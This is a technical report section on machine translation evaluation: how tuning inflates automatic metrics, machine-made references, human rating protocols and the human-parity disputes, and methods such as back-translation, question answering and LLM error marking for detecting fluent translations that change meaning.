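COMET22 was slightly better than chrF on individual passages, but chrF was better at ranking systems. We would expect this if COMET's errors are smaller but favour particular systems. Suppose chrF's score for a passage is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, while COMET's is off by only 5 but also includes two extra points for every translation from a tuned system. COMET is more reliable on any one passage. Averaging over 400 passages reduces the random error to half a point for chrF and a quarter of a point for COMET, but it doesn't reduce the two-point advantage. The actual gaps between the metrics are small, though, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

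One possible cause is text length. WMT (2026) notes that passages in its recent tests contain several sentences, whereas until 2024 each was a single sentence. COMET22 and CometKiwi22 are from 2022, so they were trained mainly on shorter texts than they now score.

Another possible explanation for the learned metrics' poor results is the switch to corrected or machine-made references, which would affect a string-overlap metric such as chrF most. But chrF also beat COMET22 in 2025, when human translators produced the references. CometKiwi22, which does not use references, came last among the metrics in the table in 2026 and among the standard metrics compared for 2025. The references therefore cannot be the main reason.

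Learned metrics may also have trouble telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three quality estimation metrics on 25,824 translations that people had rated for the 2025 competition. On a scale where 1 means a metric ranked the systems in the same order as people did and 0 means no relation, MetricX-24 scored 0.29, CometKiwi 0.17 and xCOMET 0.12. Given two translations of the same passage, the metrics gave the higher score to the one people preferred only 56% to 58% of the time. Tuning could have contributed to these results, but so could a general inability to judge output with few obvious errors.

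In 2026, the strongest language-model judges did much better than the other metrics on both passages and whole systems. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues had found that large language models did well on whole systems, but that reference-based metrics beat them on passages. Not every large language model is a good judge, since Llama 3.3 70B had a lower average than chrF.

The judges may also lose some of their lead if developers tune systems to them, as Tencent may already have done with TransRubric. TransRubric earned its high score in the table with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. That score does not directly validate Tencent's comparisons of translation models, which averaged the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model.

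The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models evaluated. Among models that reason before translating, it had the highest TransRubric average at 94.1, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 92.1. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, DeepSeek's model came fourth with 82.7, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 83.3. A judge's preference for its own output could explain the change. However, GPT-OSS-120B's scores were very close together, and without reasoning, DeepSeek's model scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on TransRubric too. Tencent's Hy-MT3 had the highest average among models without reasoning under both methods, so its lead did not depend on TransRubric alone.

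### What machine-made references reveal

Kanojia and colleagues produced some of the references for the 2026 competition, and their work shows how easily a metric can overrate the translations it is used to select. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents with various prompts and scored the candidates with quality estimation. At first, they chose the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX and CometKiwi. They then ran a language identification program on the selected translations.

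The program flagged 154 documents as in the wrong language, though nine were Indonesian texts that it had mistaken for Malay. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Some of the wrong-language texts had the best score of all the candidates for their document, so using two metrics had not prevented the problem.

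Comparing the top candidates with each other, as in MBR decoding, still left 87 flagged documents, since several candidates in the same wrong language can score well against one another. Counting errors with xCOMET didn't reveal the problem either, because the set of translations with the fewest errors included 131 documents in the wrong language.

The researchers stopped the system from selecting any documents in the wrong language by adding a penalty. They measured how many standard deviations each candidate's MetricX score was above the average for its document, then subtracted three times the language-identification program's confidence if it detected the wrong language. In a translation into Kazakh, a Russian candidate at 2.0 standard deviations, identified with 95% confidence, would drop to −0.85 and lose to a Kazakh candidate at 1.8. Without the penalty, the average MetricX score would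 have been only about 0.05 points better on its 25-point scale, so a developer could not have found the problem by looking for a suspiciously large gain.

Human ratings later showed that MetricX had also selected many translations that were much worse than the best systems could produce, a problem the language check could not detect. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the selected translations from frontier models such as GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro within two points of the strongest systems in the competition, but rated those from open models specialised in translation 14 to 17 points lower than the strongest systems. The texts in the second group were not noticeably harder, because people gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations almost the same average in both groups, 82.8 and 82.5. The specialised models may have been tuned to related metrics, but choosing the highest scorer from a large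 pool can cause this problem without such tuning.

Despite these faults, the references worked well for ranking systems with chrF. For passages that also had an independent human translation, the researchers used chrF to rank 30 systems against each kind of reference. Agreement with human judges was 0.83 with the researchers' references and 0.82 with the human ones, where 1 means identical order. They tested only chrF this way, and human references existed for only six of the 16 language pairs. Across all 16 pairs, with 38 systems, agreement using the researchers' references was 0.63.

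An average can hide one system's inflated score. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against these references but came eighth in the human evaluation. It had also written 23% of the references, so chrF partly measured how closely other systems' translations resembled its own. Its score may therefore have been too high even though nobody had tuned it to chrF. Comparing a system's automatic and human ranks thus requires checking who wrote the references as well as which metric the developers used.

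Kim and colleagues measured how much faulty references can change a ranking. They scored nine translation systems against clean references and against versions with seven kinds of deliberate fault, then counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Five of the faults reversed at most two pairs. Replacing names reversed eight pairs for chrF and BERTScore and two or three for xCOMET and MetricX-24, though other differences in those references may have contributed. References in the wrong language hardly changed the chrF ranking but did change the learned metrics' rankings.

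### Metrics with information withheld

Researchers can also test whether a metric's good results depend on the information it is supposed to use. They compare it with a sentinel metric, which is deliberately handicapped, like the two in the 2025 competition. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced one that learns to predict a translation's quality from the source text alone.

A metric that uses only the source text gives every translation of that text the same score, but it can still appear accurate. Suppose people rate two translations of an easy text 88 and 92, and two of a hard text 58 and 62. A source-only metric that gives both easy-text translations 90 and both hard-text translations 60 has a correlation of 0.99 with the human ratings, although it cannot tell which translation of either text is better. If such a metric does well in a competition, the organisers know that a metric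 can score well on their test by predicting the difficulty of the source. Other metrics may be benefiting from the same predictions.

The passage score in the 2026 competition avoids this problem because it uses differences between translations of the same passage. Those differences are always zero for a source-only metric. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues put an improved source-only metric to another use, finding difficult news, speech and social media texts for the translation competition to make the test harder for modern systems.

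A sentinel metric that scores translations without the source, like the one that outscored CometKiwi22 in 2025, could help detect inflation. Developers could run it on a system's output before and after tuning. If its score rises along with COMET's, part of the gain may come only from how the output reads. The rise would be a warning rather than proof, because a system can become more fluent and more faithful at the same time. The test would also miss tricks that depend on the source, such as copying it.

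### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

The methods above can suggest that a score is inflated, but none reliably measures by how much. Researchers can measure this reliably with human ratings of a small random sample of texts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines such ratings with metric scores for a much larger number of texts, adapting a general statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

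To compare systems A and B, people rate both systems' translations of the sampled texts, and a metric scores their translations of every text. The estimate of A's lead over B is

λ × (A's average metric lead on the unrated texts) + the average, over the rated texts, of (A's human lead − λ × A's metric lead).

The number λ determines how much influence the metric has. If it is zero, the metric drops out and only the human ratings count.

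Suppose A's developers tuned it to the metric, and the metric puts A ahead of B by 4.0 points on 9,800 unrated texts. On 200 rated texts, the metric puts A ahead by 4.2 points, but human raters put it behind by 1.0. With λ = 1, the estimate of A's lead is 4.0 + (−1.0 − 4.2) = −1.2, so B is ahead. On the rated texts, the metric exaggerates A's lead by 5.2 points. The estimate is lower than −1.0 because the rated texts favored A slightly more than the unrated ones did, by 0.2 points on the metric.

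This correction works even when the metric is badly biased. If tuning adds five points to each of A's metric scores, it adds 5λ to the first part of the formula and subtracts 5λ from the second, so the estimate does not change. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate has no systematic error for any fixed λ. In practice, they estimate the best λ from the rated texts, so the guarantee is less exact when few texts are rated. The rated and unrated texts must also be of the same kind. If people rate only news and most of the unrated texts are subtitles, the inflation may differ between them and not cancel out.

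The metric's contribution is to make the estimate more precise. Let r be the correlation between the two systems' differences in human score and their differences in metric score, text by text. If L texts have human ratings and U do not, the best λ multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by

1 − r² × U / (L + U).

When U is much larger than L, this is about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, 320 rated texts give about the same precision as 500 would without the metric. If the correlation is zero, the metric doesn't improve precision, but with the best λ it doesn't reduce it either.

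Gao and colleagues propose judging metrics by this saving, averaged over all pairs of systems. They report that it distinguishes between metrics better than the usual system-level measures and ranks them more stably. However, it doesn't measure agreement with people, because the formula squares the correlation. A metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher would save as much work as an equally consistent good one, but someone who used it without human ratings would choose the wrong system.

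If a metric inflates all of a system's scores by the same amount, their correlation with human scores stays the same, and so does the number of human ratings needed. But Pombal and colleagues found that inflation was uneven, with COMET and chrF disagreeing on about a third of the sentences. Uneven inflation that is unrelated to quality weakens the correlation, so researchers would need more human ratings to compare heavily tuned systems with the same precision. The estimate also treats the human scores as correct, so it cannot account for errors that raters overlook, such as a missing "not".

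## Can human judges be trusted to notice lost meaning?

A human rating is also a proxy for faithfulness, because raters can only take off points for errors they notice. WMT has changed its rating protocol several times in twenty years, sometimes to save money and sometimes because raters disagreed or missed too much. These changes affected the results, including whether machines now appear to translate better than people.

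### What readers notice without the source

Most people who use machine translation cannot read the original. In a 2018 pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat surveyed users' trust in a translation system after showing them good translations mixed with bad ones, which were either adequate but not fluent or fluent but not adequate. Users reacted strongly to the disfluent translations and were much less concerned about the inadequate ones, which surprised the researchers. The survey measured reported trust, not how people would act on a mistranslated lease or prescription.

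Three years later, in *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat had raters score neural translations for fluency, adequacy and believability. They defined believability as how likely the output seems to match a source the reader cannot understand. It was closely related to fluency but distinct from it, and they suggest that the difference comes from the translation's content, such as a medicine leaflet that seems to permit alcohol.

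Popović measured how many errors readers miss in this way. In *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (2020), annotators marked which parts of a translation were hard to understand and which had the wrong meaning. Of the major adequacy errors, 30% were in text that readers found fully comprehensible, and another 25% were in text they found almost comprehensible. About 70% of the omissions were also in comprehensible text.

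### From two scales to one number

WMT's first evaluations, like the DARPA programme before them, used separate five-point scales for fluency and adequacy. In 2007 Callison-Burch and WMT's other organisers measured how well judges agreed, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, but 0.37 when judges ranked several translations of a sentence. The judges' fluency and adequacy scores were also so strongly correlated that the organisers doubted whether people could separate the two qualities.

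WMT then dropped the two scales and used relative ranking for most of the next decade. A ranking doesn't show how good any translation is or why one beat another. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues point out in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) that a system that happens to appear mostly beside the best systems is at a disadvantage, so researchers have to estimate each system's strength with a statistical model, and the result is harder to interpret than an average score.

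Direct assessment replaced ranking in 2017. Raters give each translation a single score for how well it conveys the meaning of the reference or the source. A system's average score does not depend on which other systems appeared beside it, and crowd workers can do the rating cheaply. But the score does not show what the rater noticed. A score of 85 may mean that the rater saw a small error, or that they missed a large one and disliked the style.

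### The parity dispute of 2018

The first prominent claim that a machine had matched human translators rested on direct assessment. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of single sentences from WMT's 2017 news test against the Chinese source, and their scores for Microsoft's best systems did not differ significantly from those for a new professional translation.

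This definition makes parity easier to reach when raters are less careful. If they miss the errors that separate two translations, or their scores vary widely for other reasons, the difference in scores will not be statistically significant.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They used only articles originally written in Chinese and hired professional translators as raters. Each rater saw a human and a machine translation side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Raters compared isolated sentences in some cases and whole articles in others. They saw the Chinese source when judging adequacy, but only the English when judging fluency.

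| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy | Document | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency | Document | 50% | 22% | 29% |

Raters who judged adequacy on single sentences slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. They significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole documents. Some errors of meaning are visible only across sentences. For example, a system may give the same company or service a different name each time it appears, even though each sentence looks acceptable by itself.

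The professional raters preferred the human text for fluency in both conditions, which does not fit the idea that smooth machine output fools raters. The machine did best when they rated isolated sentences for adequacy.

Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way examined the same claim in *Attaining the Unattainable?* About half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English. Such text, known as translationese, is easier to translate. When the researchers kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and distinguished human from machine translations more clearly.

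A similar argument followed WMT's 2019 competition, whose results seemed to show machines matching or outperforming people in three translation directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) reports a new evaluation with more context, more proficient raters and no reference translation. The only claim that held up was parity for English-to-German.

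### Experts who mark errors

After these disputes, researchers wanted raters to justify their scores. In the MQM protocol, an annotator marks each error and assigns it a category and a severity, and a formula computes the score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) applied MQM to ten of the best entries, including human translations, for each of two language pairs in WMT's 2020 competition. The annotators were professional translators who could see the whole document. A major error usually carried a five-point penalty and a minor one a one-point penalty.

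The table shows how five of the English–German entries fared. The paraphrased version is a human translation that linguists reworded, as in the BLEU experiments.

| Entry | Error points | Rank by experts | Rank by WMT's raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 0.91 | 2 | 4 |
| Paraphrased human | 1.41 | 3 | 10 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 2.02 | 4 | 3 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2.25 | 5 | 2 |

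WMT's raters, using direct assessment, ranked two machines above Human A and put the paraphrased version last. The experts ranked all three human versions above every machine. They also clearly preferred the human translations for Chinese–English.

The paraphrased version fell to tenth place even though its meaning was mostly right. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. A rater with a minute per sentence can compare it with the source phrase by phrase, and may suspect an error wherever the two differ. Non-expert raters can therefore favor the same literal style that scores well on BLEU.

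The researchers also collected scores on a seven-point scale from both crowd workers and professionals. Some automatic metrics agreed with the expert error annotations more closely than the crowd workers' scores did. This is a problem for learned metrics as well as for crowd work, because most of COMET's training data came from direct assessment. A metric trained on such scores may inherit a preference for literal wording.

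MQM is slow and needs trained annotators, so in 2024 WMT adopted a compromise called error span annotation (ESA). The annotator marks errors as minor or major without categorising them, then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues used ESA for most language pairs in 2025 and expect its scores to be more reliable than direct assessment because the annotator has just marked the errors.

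Dropping the categories saves time, but an ESA annotation doesn't show whether a marked phrase has the wrong meaning or merely sounds odd, which is the distinction that matters most for this report.

### Several translations on one screen

For 2026, WMT planned a sampling method that would make it affordable to have people evaluate nearly every system. It also switched to contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. They still mark errors and score each translation individually rather than ranking them.

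Zouhar and colleagues give three reasons for the change. Finding an error in one translation helps annotators look for it in the others, seeing several translations gives them a better idea of what is possible, and they need to read the source only once. The new guidelines also explain what the scores mean. A translation that is complete and perfectly natural gets 85 to 100, and one with a "violation of meaning" gets 0 to 20.

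These descriptions combine meaning and naturalness, so they are hard to apply when a translation does well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a translated leaflet is natural and correct except for one reversed warning. One annotator might give it 10 because the error changes the meaning, and another might give it 75 because nearly everything is right. Both could use the guidelines to justify their score.

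The researchers tested the protocol on ten English–Japanese translations from the 2025 competition, one of them human. Professional translators scored them one, two, three or four at a time.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per passage | Gap between annotators (points) | Errors marked per passage | Place of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | joint 4th |
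| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 3rd |

Showing annotators three translations together cut annotation time by 31%, and they agreed more closely. But they also marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time, although the protocol is supposed to help them notice more. Perhaps seeing several good wordings stopped them from marking harmless differences, or perhaps they read each translation less carefully. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows how many errors the translations contained. A smaller test compared ordinary ESA with the new guidelines while showing one translation at a time. With the new guidelines, annotators took longer and marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, so the clearer instructions and tutorial may help annotators find errors more than the comparison does.

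Seeing translations together could also bias the scores. A translation's position on the screen and its similarity to its neighbours made very little difference. A translation scored slightly lower next to a stronger one, but this effect should largely cancel out if each system appears beside a varied set of others.

There is better evidence that comparison helps people find known errors. Kim and colleagues validated their benchmark of faulty references by showing native speakers the source text with a clean translation and a damaged one, in random order. The damage included reversed negations and swapped names as well as obvious faults such as typing errors. For each of three languages, two people judged 300 pairs. They preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time on average and called the rest ties.

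People can therefore detect lost meaning almost perfectly when something draws their attention to it. But the test was easy, because when a reversed negation is the only difference between two texts, the rater has just one place to check against the source. Competing translations differ in almost every phrase, and most of the differences are harmless. If all the translations shown omit the same clause, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

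### How far annotators agree

In the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues gave all the annotators for a language pair the same passages and correlated their scores. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.96. The table shows six of the twelve pairs for which correlations could be calculated, with the average scores of the worst and best entries.

| English into | Agreement | Annotators | Seconds per source word | Worst and best entry |
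|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9–78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.7–94.9 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 2 | 0.3 | 79.8–90.3 |
| Estonian | 0.53 | 8 | 1.0 | 32.4–83.1 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 39 | 1.5 | 70.5–88.4 |
| Maasai | 0.17 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.5–9.8 |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the translations. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic and got scores close to zero, so annotators could agree simply by recognising the wrong variety. The Chinese translations were nearly all good, which left annotators to disagree about details. A correlation of 0.96 therefore does not show that the Arabic annotators were better at finding lost meaning. Annotators can also agree because they overlook the same error, such as a missing "not".

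The Ukrainian annotators spent 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 words a minute. People read a single text at roughly that speed, but these annotators had to read a translation, compare it with the source and mark the errors. They may have saved time by remembering a source text from an earlier translation. Even so, they probably could not have checked every name and number. Kocmi and colleagues found that annotation speed did not predict agreement, but annotators who all miss the same error still agree with each other.

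For two pairs, Czech–German and English–Czech, a single annotator did all the work, so there was no agreement to measure.

### Where human translations rank

WMT evaluates its human reference translations as if they came from another system. According to Kim and colleagues, the reference came first in five of six language pairs in the expert evaluations of 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. In 2025 it was in the top group for six of 15 pairs.

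The six pairs are not spread evenly across the different kinds of annotator. This table groups the official results by who did the rating.

| Annotators | Language pairs | Human in top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English into Chinese, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese–Chinese | 5 of 6 |
| Linguists, researchers and students at Charles University | Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian, English–Czech | 0 of 3 |
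| High-performing bilingual crowd workers | English into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | 1 of 6 |

The pattern resembles the findings of 2018 and 2021, in which professionals saw a larger advantage for human translation than other raters did. But the groups judged different languages, and different agencies produced the references, so the kind of annotator may not explain the pattern. Microsoft's professional annotators are also a clear exception, since they ranked the human Chinese translation eleventh, more than six points behind the winner.

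Some of the cases where a machine outscored the human translation mean very little. In Maasai, the human reference came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.6 points to 9.8 on the 100-point scale. Kocmi and colleagues take these scores as a sign that even the human translation was poor. But agreement between annotators was 0.17, so the scores may reflect the annotators as much as the translations.

The Japanese results show how much a ranking can depend on the evaluation. In the official evaluation, which used ordinary ESA and 40 annotators, the human translation came first by more than three points. Zouhar and colleagues used different annotators and a smaller set of texts from the same competition, without the literary ones, and in their experiment the human translation came between third and fifth.

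Human translators came first again in the 2026 results, for which Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the scores of 44 systems in 16 language pairs. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when every annotated passage counted equally, and second when every document did. The rankings differ because a software document could contain up to 37 passages, while a spoken one was always a single passage. Translations that people had written from scratch covered only six of the language pairs, and annotators did not score all the systems on the same texts, so this is weaker evidence for human superiority than a direct comparison would be.

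### A second look at Serbian

Kocmi and colleagues also describe a detailed check of the English–Serbian ratings from 2025. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation reviewed the annotators' markings and found serious problems. The annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, but this task required Cyrillic. Annotators sometimes marked every word of a translation in the Latin alphabet as wrong without looking for other errors, yet gave such passages scores from 10 to 90.

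The researcher then annotated 40 documents again, in nine translations, marking both errors and "rewards", passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural.

| Translation | Official place | Share of words in rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | about 3.5% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | joint 2nd to 4th | about 3.5% |
| Human | 6 | 4.2% |
| GemTrans | joint 8th to 9th | 5.7% |

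GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, produced the most idiomatic text, ahead of the human translator, but had errors in 9.6% of its words. Idiomatic phrasing and correctness are therefore separate qualities, and a rater impressed by one could easily overestimate the other. However, many of GemTrans's errors were wrong word endings or faulty agreement, which readers can see without the source, so the system is not a clear example of fluent text hiding lost meaning.

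The second annotation changed several rankings. Claude 4 and a commercial system had finished above the human translation in the official ranking, but now had notably lower scores and more errors. The human translation was comparable to Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1, so the official evaluation may have underrated it. Gemini still beat the human translation on scores and error rates. Of the 15 passages without errors, seven were Gemini's, five were Shy-hunyuan-MT's and three were human. One person made these judgments, on 40 documents, without distinguishing major errors from minor ones.

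### Better translations or a preferred style?

The recent results may mean that the best systems now translate better than the people who write WMT's references. Gemini still led in Serbian after a careful second check, and the machines' wins in 2024 were based on individual errors marked by professional translators.

On the other reading, annotators reward a style that machines have learned to produce. An annotator looking for errors will give high marks to clean, conventional prose that follows the source closely. If a human translator restructures a paragraph to make it read better, the annotator may mark the change as a mistranslation, and the protocol cannot give extra credit if the change works. Kocmi and colleagues suspect something similar in literary texts, which scored surprisingly high in 2025 even though a translation without errors can still lose the author's voice. They accept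 that human translations could have ranked low because of annotators' preferences in style or vocabulary.

Both readings can be partly true, to different degrees in different languages. The evidence that raters prefer a particular style is strongest for non-experts, who in 2020 preferred literal wording, not fluency. The 2024 results are harder to explain by style preference, because the annotators were experts using the same kind of protocol under which human translators had ranked first in 2020.

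Several experiments could distinguish the two. The simplest is to count errors of meaning separately, since a system that is really more faithful should make fewer of them. The 2026 data cannot be used for this because none of the 561,481 marked errors that Kanojia and colleagues found in the official release has a category. Experts would have to classify a sample of them.

Researchers could also change the style of a translation while keeping its meaning. If linguists rewrote the human references in Gemini's style and the scores rose, the increase would measure the annotators' preference for that style. The paraphrased German reference was a similar test in the opposite direction, and crowd workers responded to it very differently from experts.

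In a third experiment, researchers would plant known errors. Suppose they deleted 20 clauses from human translations and 20 from machine translations of the same texts, and annotators noticed 15 of the deletions in the human translations and 9 in the machine translations. Omissions would then be harder to notice in the machine's smooth text, and part of its lead in the ratings would be false. If annotators noticed 15 in both, the ratings could still be too high, but by the same amount for human and machine translations.

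Even if the machines' win held up under all these tests, it would be a win over one particular kind of human translation. WMT's references come from professional agencies, but Kocmi and colleagues note that the references don't necessarily get the editing that a published novel or a sworn translation would. Having a second translator revise them before the evaluation would show how much of the machines' lead depends on using unrevised references.

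## Which methods detect a fluent translation that changes the meaning?

Experts cannot check every translation, so developers use automatic detectors to flag the ones most likely to be wrong. Flagging a single translation is harder than ranking two systems, because errors in the scores no longer average out over hundreds of texts. A detector also needs a threshold, the score at which it flags a translation, and when serious errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms. If one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, reviewers will read about 50 false alarms for every hallucination.

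### The translation model's own signals

A translation system computes a probability for each word it writes, so averaging the logarithms of these probabilities measures its confidence with almost no extra computation.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this signal on hallucinations that a German–English system had produced without artificial noise. Such hallucinations are rare, so the researchers looked mainly among the translations that various detectors scored worst. Annotators labelled 3,415 translations and found that about one in ten was a hallucination. The system's own confidence identified hallucinations better than the earlier detectors, and about as well as methods that need a reference translation.

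Confidence is a poor guide to a single wrong word, though. Suppose a system reverses an instruction by writing "The patient may take the tablets with alcohol", and gives "may" a probability of 0.5 and every other word 0.8. The geometric mean of these probabilities, which is equivalent to the average logarithm, is 0.75. If the system instead writes the correct translation but with "pills" for "tablets", and gives "pills" a probability of 0.2 and every other word 0.8, the mean is 0.69. A detector would therefore flag the harmless synonym before the reversed instruction.

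A system should also draw little on the source when it produces a translation unrelated to it. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured the source's relative contribution to each prediction, much as Voita, Sennrich and Titov had done. On Guerreiro's data, this measure was about twice as accurate as the system's confidence at detecting the most severe hallucinations. The method requires access to the network's internals, which companies that sell translation online rarely provide.

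This check would probably miss the tablets error as well, because every word of the English version has a German counterpart. Researchers can reverse the check by looking for source words that contributed little to any part of the translation. "Nicht" might then stand out, but so might an article or particle that English doesn't need.

### Comparing the meanings of two sentences

A separate model can compare the source and the translation directly. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder from Google, turns each sentence into a vector, much as COMET does. If s is the source vector and t the translation vector, their similarity is

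(s · t) / (|s| × |t|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The comparison takes one pass of a fairly small model per sentence.

In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2023) compared LaBSE with other detectors on the same German–English data. They set each detector to catch 90% of the hallucinations and measured how many of the other translations it wrongly flagged. The attention method in the table flags a translation when the network's attention is spread unusually over the source.

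| Detector | False alarms (approximate) |
|---|---|
| LaBSE similarity | 27% |
| Attention pattern | 48% |
| CometKiwi | 54% |
| The system's own confidence | 59% |

These rates would be lower on ordinary text, because the data set contains many suspicious translations. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the rates. A simple similarity score did much better than CometKiwi, even though CometKiwi was trained on human ratings. One likely reason is that those ratings mostly distinguish ordinary translations from slightly better ones and include few complete hallucinations.

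LaBSE is less suited to the tablets example. The sentences with and without "not" both involve the same patient, tablets and alcohol, so their vectors are likely to be close. Dale and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and it detected hallucinations nearly as well as LaBSE. The entailment model should be better at detecting a missing "not", since developers train such models to recognise contradictions, and "may take" contradicts "must not take". But the test was on hallucinations, so it doesn't establish how often the model would detect this error.

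Results from one language pair may not apply to others. For *HalOmi* (2023), another study led by Dale, annotators labelled hallucinations and omissions by the multilingual model NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions, including some into and out of Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Conclusions researchers had drawn from a single language pair largely did not hold across these directions. A developer would therefore need labelled examples in each language to choose a detector and its threshold, but these are scarcest for the languages where systems hallucinate most.

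### Translating back and asking questions

Someone who cannot read the translation can have a system translate it back into the original language, then compare the result with the original. For the faulty leaflet, the back-translation would read "Der Patient darf die Tabletten mit Alkohol einnehmen", and any careful German reader could see that "nicht" was missing.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested quality estimation and back-translation with physicians, who had to decide whether to give patients machine translations of emergency department discharge instructions. Quality estimation scores helped them judge which translations to rely on overall, but back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which quality estimation missed. Unlike a score, which only signals that something may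 be wrong, a back-translation shows the physician what the patient might read.

Back-translation requires one extra translation and someone's time to compare the texts. It also misses errors that the second translation undoes. In the social media post that used the Chinese word for "metre" as slang for money, "metres" in the English question would probably be translated back into the same Chinese word, and the back-translation would look perfect. The second system can also make its own mistakes, which cause false alarms. Somers (2005) concluded in *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* that comparing the original with its back-translation was a poor way to judge a system.

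Asking questions can replace some of the reader's work. AskQE (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) works in four steps:

1. A language model lists facts that follow from the source and writes questions about them.
2. It answers the questions using the source.
3. It answers them again using a back-translation of the output.
4. A program compares each pair of answers.

On biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors, AskQE agreed with human ratings more closely than the other quality estimation methods tested, and it made better decisions about which translations to accept. Because it shows the questions and the conflicting answers, a user who doesn't know the target language can see what seems to have changed.

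In the tablets example, detecting the error depends on which question is asked. "May the patient take the tablets with alcohol?" should get "no" from the source and "yes" from the back-translation. "What must the patient not take with alcohol?" would get "the tablets" from both, because the question supplies the missing "not". The answering model may also have learned that alcohol is usually unsafe with medicine and answer "no" regardless of the text. Even if the answers conflict, a program that compares words can rate them as similar, as with "not with alcohol" and "with alcohol".

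*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole paragraphs with a method called TREQA. A language model uses each candidate translation to answer questions about key information in the source or reference. On literary texts, TREQA was competitive with the best metrics at ranking translations and sometimes beat them, although it was not trained to match human ratings. Both methods need several language-model calls per text, and neither can detect a change to information that the questions don't cover.

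### Language models that mark errors

A language model can also read the source and translation together and list the errors. In the standard version, *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), GPT-4 receives three worked examples and records each error's location, category and severity, much as an MQM annotator would. The method uses the same examples for every language pair, so it needs no new training data or references.

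Newer methods split the task into separate checks. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a method that runs the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, three times. The accuracy check reads the source and the translation, the fluency check reads only the translation, and the check for consistent names and terms reads only the translation of the whole document. In one German translation of a Czech article about a factory that made files (the tool), the accuracy check found "Tradition der Pilger", "tradition of the pilgrims", where the source had a tradition of file-making. The phrase is correct German, so only a comparison with the source could reveal the error.

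FACET records omissions on the source text, so it can mark a missing clause even when the translation has no wrong word to mark. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) defines an error as a stretch of text copied from the translation. It could mark "may" in the faulty leaflet, but if the whole warning were missing, there would be nothing to copy.

The list of error types in the prompt also affects which errors a judge finds. *Rubric-as-Experts* notes that a narrow list misses real errors, while a broad one produces false alarms. Its method first filters out translations that seem to need no further evaluation, then chooses a short, medium or long list for each of the others. The filter saves work, but it might exclude a translation that reverses an instruction if the translation reads smoothly.

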